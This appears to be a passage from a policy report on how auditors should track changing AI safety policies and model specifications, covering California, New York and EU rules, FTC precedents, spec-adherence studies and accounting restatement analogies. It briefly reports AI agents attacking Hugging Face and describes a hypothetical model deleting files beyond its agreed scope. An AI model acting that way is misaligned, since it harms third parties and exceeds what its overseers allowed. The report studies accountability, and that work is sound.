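The insider exclusion of May 2025 was a relaxation made just before a release. Its log entry was fairly good, since it named the two groups that Anthropic had excluded and gave a reason. If the board approved the text a week before it took effect, the trust had read the same draft, and Anthropic published it on time, the change would still pass all four tests.

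These tests show whether the right people made the decision, but not whether they understood it. To find out, an auditor can check the board papers for the cases that would get a different answer under the new wording, the company's compliance with the old standard at the time, and the date of the next release. If management called the change minor and didn't tell the board that the company could not meet the old wording, the approval was valid but badly informed.

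The auditor could not call this a breach, because Anthropic's clause does not specify what the board must see. The auditor could report it as an observation, but even that may fall outside the brief, since Anthropic's annual third-party review is to focus on procedure. A reviewer who kept strictly to that brief would report no problems.

An auditor can check that a change was properly approved and also describe its effect, without judging whether the board should have made it. There is a reasonable case for checking only the approval, because directors are responsible for the company's policy and an auditor who second-guesses each amendment may end up writing it. But the auditor can describe the effect neutrally by writing, for example, "The board approved this change in accordance with the policy, and it excludes two groups of insiders whom the previous version covered."

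Developers could also write a better clause on changes, requiring them to say when a change loosens a commitment, give reasons, and tell the board whether a current model is close to the limit the rule sets. Even people who think a company should be free to loosen its promises could accept these requirements. The first two would require little of a developer beyond being open about the change.

### California's duty to publish and justify

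Since 1 January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety policy and comply with it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, calls this policy a "frontier AI framework". The requirement applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company revisits and updates it and what would trigger an update. The company must review it at least once a year.

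If the company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law does not define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. Courts might borrow the usual test from securities law, under which information is material if a reasonable person would consider it important. An auditor could instead treat any change as material if it alters what the framework requires in a realistic case. The two tests would give the same result for most of the changes discussed so far, including the insider exclusion, but a change that affects one obscure case might be material only under the second. The second test is safer for developers to follow because publishing a justification is far easier than defending the lack of one.

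SB 53's 30-day period for publishing a change starts after the change, whereas an agency's 30-day period comes before it. Under SB 53 alone, a company could apply a new version of its framework for weeks before anyone outside saw it. A company that revised its framework as often as Anthropic revised its policy in the spring of 2026 could adopt, use and replace a version before it had to publish anything. It would presumably still have to publish the replaced version and a justification, but that version would no longer apply by then. Anthropic's promise to publish by the effective date is stricter than SB 53's requirement.

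The law also sets no standard for the justification. A phrase like "to better track the threat model of concern", from Anthropic's change log for May 2026, might be enough. California does require a company that redacts its published framework to describe and justify the redaction and to keep the unredacted text for five years. That text should help anyone who later has to reconstruct a replaced version.

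It isn't obvious which of a company's documents SB 53 covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says in a footnote that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, one of which it published in December 2025. The two kinds of document differ in scope. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats. SB 53 covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

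An auditor therefore has to follow two version histories, because a change to the voluntary policy does not automatically modify the legal framework. For example, Anthropic redefined its threshold for novel biological weapons on 26 May 2026. The auditor should check whether the compliance framework contained a similar threshold. If it did, and Anthropic changed both that day, the justification was due by 25 June. If Anthropic changed only the voluntary policy, it would still have been legally required to follow the framework's old threshold.

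A company that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The framework has to describe the company's process for updates, so skipping a step in that process, such as a promised board vote, could count as breaking the framework. The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size, at 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the duty begins, although several violations could add up.

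SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can avoid the penalty by removing the commitment first and publishing a reason. This gives companies an incentive to promise less that they did not have before they could be fined for breaking a promise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, lists how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make. Requiring more detail would reduce what a company can gain by deleting it.

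The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to follow the framework. It covers materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about catastrophic risk from a company's models or how the company manages it. A company that called an important relaxation a clarification could therefore violate the ban even if the change itself was lawful. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company would probably argue that it honestly considered the change a clarification.

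### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's rule on material modifications almost word for word and, like California's law, leaves the term undefined. Its content requirements are slightly stricter, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. A first violation now costs up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

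New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the Act. The office could define "material modification" before a court has to, and can consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. California has no equivalent process for defining this term. Its Department of Technology will review each year only the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

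The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Measure 1.3 requires a change log for every update, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. Under Measure 1.4, signatories must send the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming an update.

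| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | "Material" modifications, undefined | "Material" modifications, undefined | Every update |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days |
| Who receives the text | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Reasons required | A justification | A justification | How and why the framework changed |
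| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's approach avoids the argument over what is material, because the company must log and submit even minor edits. Materiality affects only when the company must reassess the framework, which it has to do every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence has been or will be materially undermined. The reassessment must list any departures from the framework since the last one and the reasons for them. This is close to requiring a self-review like the one Anthropic published in 2024, but the public may never see it, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the framework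 and its updates, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Companies can also submit plans to the AI Office without being bound by them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats information about future developments and business activities as "subject to change", which probably covers goals like those in Anthropic's Roadmap. Meta declined to sign the Code, so the five-day deadline and the change log don't apply to it directly, but it still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

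### Enforcement so far

None of the three authorities appears to have brought a case over a changed safety policy. New York's law is not yet in force. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Illinois has also enacted a law that covers safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and that law will add another enforcer.

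Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that a watchdog, the Midas Project, has accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The group alleges that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its new models. If the allegation is right, OpenAI could not cure the breach by deleting the commitment afterwards. SB 53 does not specify which version of a framework a court should apply, but nothing in it suggests that a modification excuses earlier conduct.

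In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Pho (2026) had already reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law's definitions of a critical safety incident include loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury.

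The suit may still become the first in which a court judges whether a developer followed its own safety rules. To prove that allegation, the state will have to show which internal policies applied in the weeks before the attack, including any that OpenAI has since rewritten. Internal policies have no public change log, so the evidence has to come from the company. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

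California may also come to rely less on rules that companies write for themselves and more on state-written standards, which developers can't amend. Three days after the attorney general announced the suit, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### Changing a promise after people have relied on it

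The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has a longer record with companies that rewrite public promises. Its leading case concerned Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting the information to marketers. In June it revised the policy to allow this, and kept renting out information collected under the old promise.

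In 2004, the FTC brought three charges against Gateway. The first alleged that the original promise was deceptive because Gateway had broken it while it was still in force. The second alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. The third alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by promising to notify them of material changes and then failing to do so. Gateway settled without admitting a violation. It agreed to get customers' express consent before sharing information collected under the old policy, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

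The first two charges separate conduct before the change from conduct after it, much as an auditor would by applying the version in force on each date. Gateway's revision did not excuse the rentals in April and May. The original promise also still applied to the older information after the revision, which limited how the company could use it. The FTC did not object to the new policy for information collected after customers had been told about it.

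The agency has used the same reasoning since. In 2011 it charged Facebook with overriding users' existing privacy choices when it changed its site in 2009. In 2023 it charged 1Health.io, a genetic testing company, with unfairly adopting a policy that widened the sharing of data it already held. In February 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of customers' data could be unfair or deceptive.

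This reasoning fits safety policies poorly. Gateway's customers had handed over something they could not take back, in return for a promise about it. Most people who read a safety policy have given the developer nothing. A developer that weakens a threshold also usually applies the new wording to later decisions, which the FTC's cases allow if the company gives notice. When a developer says in its safety policy that the policy will change, it is even harder to show that anyone reasonably expected a permanent promise.

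The closest parallel would be a commitment about a model that already exists. Suppose a developer promises to protect a model's weights against insiders, sells year-long contracts to businesses that ask about security, and then removes the protection halfway through. Those customers relied on the promise and may be unable to leave. To prove the change unfair, the FTC would have to show substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. People whom a stolen model might harm can hardly avoid the danger, but the FTC would have difficulty presenting a small increase in the chance of theft as substantial injury. Its case is somewhat easier because it can act on likely as well as actual injury.

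Deception is a more promising basis for an FTC case. A company that claims to follow its safety policy when it doesn't has made a false claim, whether or not it later changes the policy. The FTC would still have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, which may be easy to show for a bank choosing a supplier but hard for someone using a free chatbot. California's case against OpenAI uses a similar theory under state law and adds a nuisance claim to address the danger to people who were never customers.

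The FTC opened inquiries into AI developers in 2026, but it does not appear to have publicly accused any of them of changing a safety policy retroactively. Its investigators could still come across such a change indirectly. If they ask whether a safety statement was true when the company made it, and the company answers with its current policy, they will need the older version to judge the answer.

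## Which version of a model specification to test a model against

When Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must see an unredacted Risk Report, its staff could follow the new rule the same day. A model's behaviour, however, comes mostly from months of training, and editing the specification afterwards does not change what it learned. Judging conduct by the version in force on the day works well for safety policies, but it can fault a model for not following a rule written after its training ended.

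Developers can change some behaviour at once by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company did this on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A specification can also contain promises about the company's own conduct. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) highlights the company's promise never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. An auditor can judge that promise like any commitment in a safety policy, because the company can keep it without training the model.

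### Training, release and test dates

For behaviour that does depend on training, an auditor could use the version from the time of training, release or testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, then added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec on 18 August. If a tester finds in December that the model breaks a rule first introduced in that section, the model fails under the version in force at testing but not under the one in force at release. It probably doesn't fail under the version from the time of training either, unless OpenAI had already trained it on a draft of the new section.

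Testing a model against the version of the specification used in training shows whether the training worked. Testing against the version published at release shows whether the company launched a model that matched its public description, and testing against the current version shows whether someone reading the specification today can rely on it. If the auditor has to assign fault, the release version seems the fairest of the three, because the company could have tested the model against it, delayed the launch or disclosed the gaps.

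The release date can still be a misleading guide to which version applies. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, 19 days after its latest revision of the Spec, so most of the model's training probably took place under the earlier version. A model can also change before the Spec does. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to recognise distress better, and 24 days later extended the Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania.

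### The Model Spec since 2024

The table lists the main dated versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and a notable change in each.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First version |
| 12 February 2025 | Second version, which OpenAI put in the public domain |
| 12 September 2025 | Rules for agents on staying within an agreed scope and controlling side effects |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model |
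| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | New guidance on false premises; removal of advice for models that predate reasoning training |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; lower authority for the rule on side effects |

There may be others, since OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would stop writing a blog post for every update. But it keeps an archive of every released version from the second onwards, so an auditor can usually recover the exact wording.

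OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 version, whose five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the company changed some default behaviours and wrote new guidance on using context, such as memories of earlier conversations.

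The change to OpenAI's rule on side effects matters most for testing agents. Under this rule, the model should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that OpenAI had moved the rule from root level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to user level, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz disliked the change but relayed Claude Opus's view that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. Overall, Mowshowitz thought the new Spec was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

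### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic has published far fewer versions. The first came out in May 2023, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced it on 21 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), the company made the change partly because Claude struggled to apply the first version's instructions to new situations. Anthropic does not appear to have announced another version since January 2026.

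The new constitution relies more on explained principles, so when no rule covers a case, Claude should now reason from the purpose behind the guidance. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) notes that the document also contains hard constraints, including a ban on helping with biological weapons, and that Anthropic uses it to generate training data and rank responses.

Anthropic published only two versions in almost three years, but it may have trained some models in between on a version that the public never saw, rather than on the 2023 text. Before the January publication, Richard Weiss, a user, had elicited a draft of the newer document from a Claude model. Anthropic also significantly updated its safety training after the Claude 4 models showed problems such as greater susceptibility to jailbreaks, so two generations could behave differently even if both were trained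 on the same text.

Differences between versions of the constitution are also harder to turn into tests. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), which an OpenAI researcher wrote in a personal capacity, describes the Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules with set levels of authority, whereas the constitution is meant to describe what makes Claude what it is. An auditor can look up whether a user may override a particular rule in the Spec, but a new paragraph about Claude's character might slightly affect thousands of conversations without determining Claude's response in any of them.

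### What the companies say about the gap

In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" and that training may lag behind updates to it. OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour, miss rare cases, or produce the right answers for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. When training accidentally teaches behaviour inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the model or the Spec.

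Changing the Spec may be right if the model's behaviour is better than the rule, but it also turns a failed test into a pass without changing the model. An auditor should check what the company knew when it made the change, as with a loosened threshold in a safety policy.

OpenAI repeated the general warning with the October revision. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new training methods.

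Anthropic likewise warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. On the web page that hosts it, *Claude's Constitution*, the company promises to be open about such gaps, for example in its system cards. Anthropic also limits the constitution to its mainline, general-access models, because some specialised models don't fully fit it. An auditor should therefore check that the constitution applies to a model before testing for breaches.

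These warnings are honest, but they don't specify which rules a particular model fails to follow. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal by Chan from the research organisation GovAI, points out that a developer could respond to public criticism by changing its specification without changing the model. People reading the specification would see an improvement, but the model would behave as it did before.

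### Studies of whether models follow their specifications

Researchers have begun to measure the gap between specifications and model behaviour, though they don't always make clear which version of a specification they used. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements taken from published specifications. A model generated the test prompts, and three models judged the responses. The tests checked whether a developer's specification, its model's answers and its own model's judgement of those answers were consistent. Compliance rates differed by up to 20 percent between developers.

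*SpecEval* appeared in September 2025, so the version of OpenAI's specification it used probably predates that month's revision. Its findings on rules that OpenAI kept may still hold for the same models, but it could not have covered the agent rules that OpenAI added on 12 September. *SpecEval* also tested earlier and later models from the same developer against the same specification. If that specification is newer than the earlier model, some of the apparent improvement may come from the choice of version.

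*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for weak points in the specifications themselves. It tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between two values. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common. The study attributes many of these problems to contradictory or ambiguous principles.

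These violation rates are unlikely to hold after a good revision of the specification, because a developer would want to clarify the scenarios with the most violations first. The method should remain useful for longer. The exact version therefore matters a great deal, but the study's summary of its results does not include it. A later paper, *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), addresses the same problem by using language models to look for conflicts within a specification. If two rules conflict and neither takes priority, a failed test may be better evidence of a flaw in the specification than of a flaw in the model.

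*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short rubric. A response counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
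| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The highest scorer is also the grader, so a check with graders from other companies would be useful. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often situations like them arise. The test also leaves out images, agents and adversarial prompts.

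Guo and Wolfe expected some increase because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. OpenAI considers this effect small but does not appear to have published its size. Suppose 30 of the 596 prompts tested rules that OpenAI wrote after training GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o failed all 30 while GPT-5 Thinking passed them. Without those prompts, GPT-4o would score about 76 percent and GPT-5 Thinking about 88 percent, and the gap would shrink from 17 points to roughly 13.

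OpenAI could measure the effect by grading both models against both an early and a recent version of the Spec. It wouldn't need to rerun prompts it had already used, because the recorded responses are still good evidence of what the models did. The grader can judge them against another version once someone has updated the rubric. New rules need new prompts, and some old prompts become irrelevant. The October 2026 revision retired most of the detailed style guidance, so the March total is not a score for the current Spec.

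Anthropic's test is probably more sensitive to a revision. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the method in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an investigator model that is briefed on 40 areas where the constitution is specific enough to call for something different from the defaults of a generally well-behaved model. The investigator builds scenarios around those differences, and a grader scores each transcript from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Because the test concentrates on distinctive passages, rewriting a few of them could change the results considerably. Scores for models that Anthropic trained before January 2026 would also need careful interpretation.

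A study that doesn't use a specification avoids this difficulty. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) recorded which principles 27 models favoured when principles conflicted. Each model faced ten scenarios in 21 wordings, with the options in both orders, making 420 trials. An answer counted only if the model chose the same principle in both orders, which models did in 50 to 97 percent of pairs. Revising a specification cannot change these results, but finding out whether a model follows its developer's rules still requires comparing them with a dated version of the specification.

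### A model that outlives a rule

GPT-5.6 Sol was still available in ChatGPT in early December 2026, after two revisions of the Model Spec. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* gives 23 December as the target date for retiring it there. The model is therefore a possible example of what happens when a rule changes while a model is in use.

Suppose a user asks a model to tidy a folder and tells it not to report which files it permanently deletes. Assume that the rule on side effects was already at root level in July, and that the later change in level affected what the model should do. The model should then report the deletions anyway under the old text, but respect the user's instruction under the October text. The correct diagnosis depends on which text OpenAI used in training, which outsiders don't know.

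| Behaviour in December | If OpenAI trained it on the old text | If OpenAI trained it on a draft of the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the deletions | Outdated model | Training failure |
| Does not report them | Training failure that the new text conceals | Successful training, but misleading publication until 29 October |

In the top left case, the model does what OpenAI trained it to do, but the rule has since changed. An auditor should report the mismatch without treating it as a failure of training. In the bottom left case, the model does not behave as it was trained to and passes a test against the current text only by luck. In the bottom right case, OpenAI would have spent the summer telling the public that users couldn't switch off the reports while offering a model trained to let them. OpenAI's warning that the Spec can be ahead of its models would not cover a Spec that was behind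 one.

If the model also deleted files outside the folder, the auditor could report a training failure under either version. The agent rules of September 2025 limit the model to the agreed scope, and nothing suggests that OpenAI has dropped that limit.

An outdated model can also make a developer's public statements misleading. If OpenAI told customers in November that they could switch off the reports, without excluding GPT-5.6 Sol, the claim would be false for anyone using that model. A general warning that models are imperfect would be a poor defence, because the company would know which model still followed the old rule.

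The explanation that a model is outdated should also have a time limit. OpenAI aims to write no more than three months ahead, which suggests a limit of 29 January 2027 for the October text. The model's planned retirement from ChatGPT falls well within that limit, but OpenAI often keeps older models available to developers for longer. It removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October but kept it in the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. Those companies may prefer a model that doesn't change, so retraining it to match each revision could do more harm than good. Labelling the model with the version it follows would serve them better.

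### A record for each model

A short record for each model would let an auditor choose the right box in the table. It should contain:

- the exact snapshot of the model, with the products and dates in which the company offered it
- the specification text used in the last stages of training, including unpublished drafts
- the published version at release, with the rules the company knew the model did not follow
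- later changes to the model or its system prompt, and any new rule they were meant to put into effect

The snapshot is necessary because a product name can cover several models. On 29 October, the day of the latest Spec revision, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users but left the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged. The *Changelog* also warns developers that the name "chat-latest" points to a snapshot that OpenAI updates regularly. Two testers could use the same name a week apart and test different models.

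Chan proposes that developers use system cards to report a test for every behaviour in the specification, or explain why there isn't one, and to describe how the specification influences the training data. Adding a version number to each of these entries would take little work. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already have to submit their specifications to the AI Office, so they could send the confidential parts of the record there too.

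Chan also worries that pressure to show adherence could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out difficult behaviours. Auditors would add to that pressure if they counted every outdated model as a breach, and a developer could avoid the finding by keeping a new rule private until all its models followed it. The public would then lose the chance to criticise the rule before training made it harder to change.

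## How other kinds of audit treat a rule that changes

Accountants and security auditors have dealt with changing rules for decades, but their conventions differ. Investors want to compare this year's profit with last year's, so accountants often recalculate old figures under the new rule. A cloud provider's customers want to know whether its security worked all year, so auditors test each control for the months it ran. Readers of a review of an AI developer probably want to know both whether the company kept the promises in force at the time and whether its record is improving.

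### Restating company accounts

In the United States, a shop that bought identical lamps for $10 in spring and $12 in summer can choose which cost to count when it sells one. The first-in, first-out method (FIFO) uses $10, and the last-in, first-out method (LIFO) uses $12. The choice of method is an accounting policy. The shop also has to guess how many customers will return faulty lamps, and that guess is an accounting estimate.

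Companies in most other countries follow the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*, known as IAS 8, a company may change a policy voluntarily only if the new one gives readers reliable and more relevant information. As far as is practicable, it must then:

1. recalculate the figures for every earlier year in the accounts as if it had always used the new policy
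2. adjust the opening balances of the earliest of those years for the effect on the years before it
3. disclose the nature of the change, the reasons why the new policy is better, and the effect on each line of the accounts in each year

A change in an accounting estimate applies only to the current and later years. If customers return twice as many lamps as a shop expected, the shop raises its estimate of returns but leaves last year's accounts alone, because the old estimate was reasonable given what it knew then. But a company that overlooked reliable information it had, or could reasonably have obtained, when it issued its accounts has made an error, and it must correct the earlier figures if the error is material.

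The IASB also forbids companies from using hindsight when they correct past figures. For example, a company that miscalculated what it owed staff for unused sick leave has to correct the figure without considering a severe flu season that came later.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) adopted much the same approach for American companies in *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005). The rule is now part of ASC 250 in the American accounting code, as Deloitte's *Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* sets out. Before the 2005 standard, a company usually included the whole accumulated effect of a voluntary change in its profit for the year it switched, which made that year hard to compare with others.

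In its main example, the FASB describes a company that moves from LIFO to FIFO at the start of its third year.

| Year | Profit under LIFO | Profit under FIFO | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $648 | $636 | −$12 |
| 2 | $540 | $576 | +$36 |
| 3 | $470 | $482 | +$12 |

These columns show that profit fell every year under either method, and that the switch made the two most recent years look better. Auditors could use the same layout for dual reporting, in which they state a result under both the old and the new version of a rule.

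The FASB has a stricter rule for changes in the middle of a year. A company that changes its method in July must also recalculate the earlier quarters of that year. The exception for impracticable recalculations covers previous years but not these quarters. If the company can't recalculate them, it must wait until the start of a later financial year to change its method, so a year's accounts never mix two methods.

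### What restatement offers an AI audit

Companies can recalculate past accounts under a new rule because this changes a measurement without clearing anyone of wrongdoing. If an AI developer loosens a threshold, recalculating its compliance record under the new threshold would erase old breaches. Auditors should therefore recalculate only the figures that readers compare over time, such as the number of models past a threshold or of late evaluations.

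The accounting distinction between policies and estimates carries over fairly well to AI safety commitments. A capability threshold resembles an accounting policy, and a model's measured ability resembles an estimate. If testers find a better way to draw out a model's abilities and its score rises, the developer has a new estimate. If the developer decides that the same score no longer calls for safeguards, it has changed its policy.

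Under IAS 8, a company that can't easily tell whether it has changed an accounting policy or an accounting estimate treats the change as one of estimate. AI auditors should probably do the opposite and treat an unclear change as a change of policy. Otherwise, a developer could describe a looser threshold as a better measurement and never have to show how its earlier models fare under both the old and new thresholds.

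In its February Risk Report, Anthropic overlooked the missing classifiers on the human feedback platforms. If it could reasonably have found that gap when writing the report, an accountant would call the omission an error and correct the old figure, much as Anthropic later corrected its risk rating.

The ban on hindsight also applies to audits of AI developers. Whichever wording an auditor applies to Anthropic's August verdict on automated research, they should use only the data the company had in August.

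If the American rule on mid-year changes had covered Risk Reports, Anthropic would have had to reassess the models in its February report under the thresholds it adopted in May and July, or keep the old thresholds until January 2027. A developer shouldn't have to wait to make a change that closes a gap in its safeguards. A rule that covered only reporting could let the developer adopt a new threshold at any time, as long as it also published the result under that threshold for every model it had already assessed that year.

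### The auditor's paragraph and the preferability letter

American auditors have their own duties when a company changes its accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, set them out in the PCAOB's *AS 2820* (2008). The auditor checks four things:

- whether the new method is a generally accepted one
- whether the company has accounted for the effect of the change correctly
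- whether it has disclosed the change adequately
- whether it has justified the new method as preferable

If the auditor accepts a material change in accounting method, they add a titled paragraph straight after the opinion, identifying the change and pointing to the company's note about it. The auditor repeats the paragraph every year until all the years in the accounts use the new method. If the company has recalculated all of those years using the new method, the paragraph is needed only once.

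If a material change fails any of the four checks, the auditor must give a qualified opinion (the accounts are fair except for this point) or an adverse one (they are not fair). According to the *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accounts with either kind of opinion don't meet the SEC's filing rules, and the SEC treats the filing as late.

When a company voluntarily changes an accounting method, the SEC also requires a "preferability letter", in which the auditor states whether the new method is preferable in the company's circumstances. The company files the letter once, as Exhibit 18 to a quarterly or annual report. *Instruction H(f) and Preferability* (1977), a law review article from soon after the rule began, describes the rule's aim as allowing only changes that improve financial reporting.

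Arthur Andersen (1976), then one of the largest accounting firms, petitioned against the requirement. It objected that each auditor would have to choose subjectively among many alternative methods, because the SEC and the profession had allowed them all but had never agreed on criteria for ranking them.

The SEC staff's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins* covers how an auditor should assess a company's change of accounting method. If no criteria exist for judging the change, the auditor considers the company's circumstances and may rely on management's business judgement unless it seems unreasonable. For example, an auditor shouldn't accept a planned expansion as the reason for a change if the company can't pay for the expansion. A company that later wants to return to its old method must justify that change too. If two companies whose circumstances seem similar change in opposite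 directions, the staff ask why.

Audits of AI developers could easily adopt the paragraph, but the letter would be harder to adopt. Arthur Andersen's objection is stronger for safety policies, because nobody has listed the acceptable thresholds, let alone ranked them. It is also unclear what "preferable" would mean for a safety policy, whereas in accounting it means more informative for readers. A new capability threshold could be more informative, safer, or just as safe at a lower cost, and an auditor who vouched for any of these would be reviewing whether the policy is adequate, not whether the company complied with it.

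A narrower letter would be workable. In it, the auditor could confirm that the developer's stated reasons match the evidence the developer had when it made the change, and could reject plans the developer has no means of carrying out. If a developer loosened a threshold on the grounds that a new monitoring system would compensate, the auditor would check that the system existed or at least had staff and a budget. California requires developers to publish a justification, but does not require anyone outside the company to check it.

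SEC staff also warn that matching competitors may not justify a change if the competitors' method isn't better. The same caution would be useful in auditing AI developers, who often cite their rivals when they relax a commitment. An auditor could accept that as an explanation for the change without accepting it as evidence that the new rule is sound.

### Assurance on non-financial claims

Most claims in a safety policy are not about money. The closest general standard for checking them is *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), known as ISAE 3000. It was issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which is a different body from the IASB, and it suits almost any check of a subject against criteria. Specialist evaluators could use it too, provided they met rules on ethics and quality control as demanding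 as those for accounting firms.

Before accepting the work, the auditor has to decide whether the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria have five qualities, and a safety policy could fall short on any of them.

| Quality | What it means | How a safety policy could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers make decisions | A threshold uses a test that every new model passes |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing likely to affect those decisions | A rule covers released models but not powerful ones in internal use |
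| Reliability | Different auditors would reach much the same result | An exclusion depends on an undefined phrase, such as "systems that process model weights" |
| Neutrality | The criteria are free from bias | The company picks a cut-off after seeing its model's score |
| Understandability | Readers can follow the result | The report cites six versions by number and doesn't explain how they differ |

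Readers must also be able to see the criteria, so a developer that keeps only its current policy online would create a problem for an auditor whose report relies on an older version.

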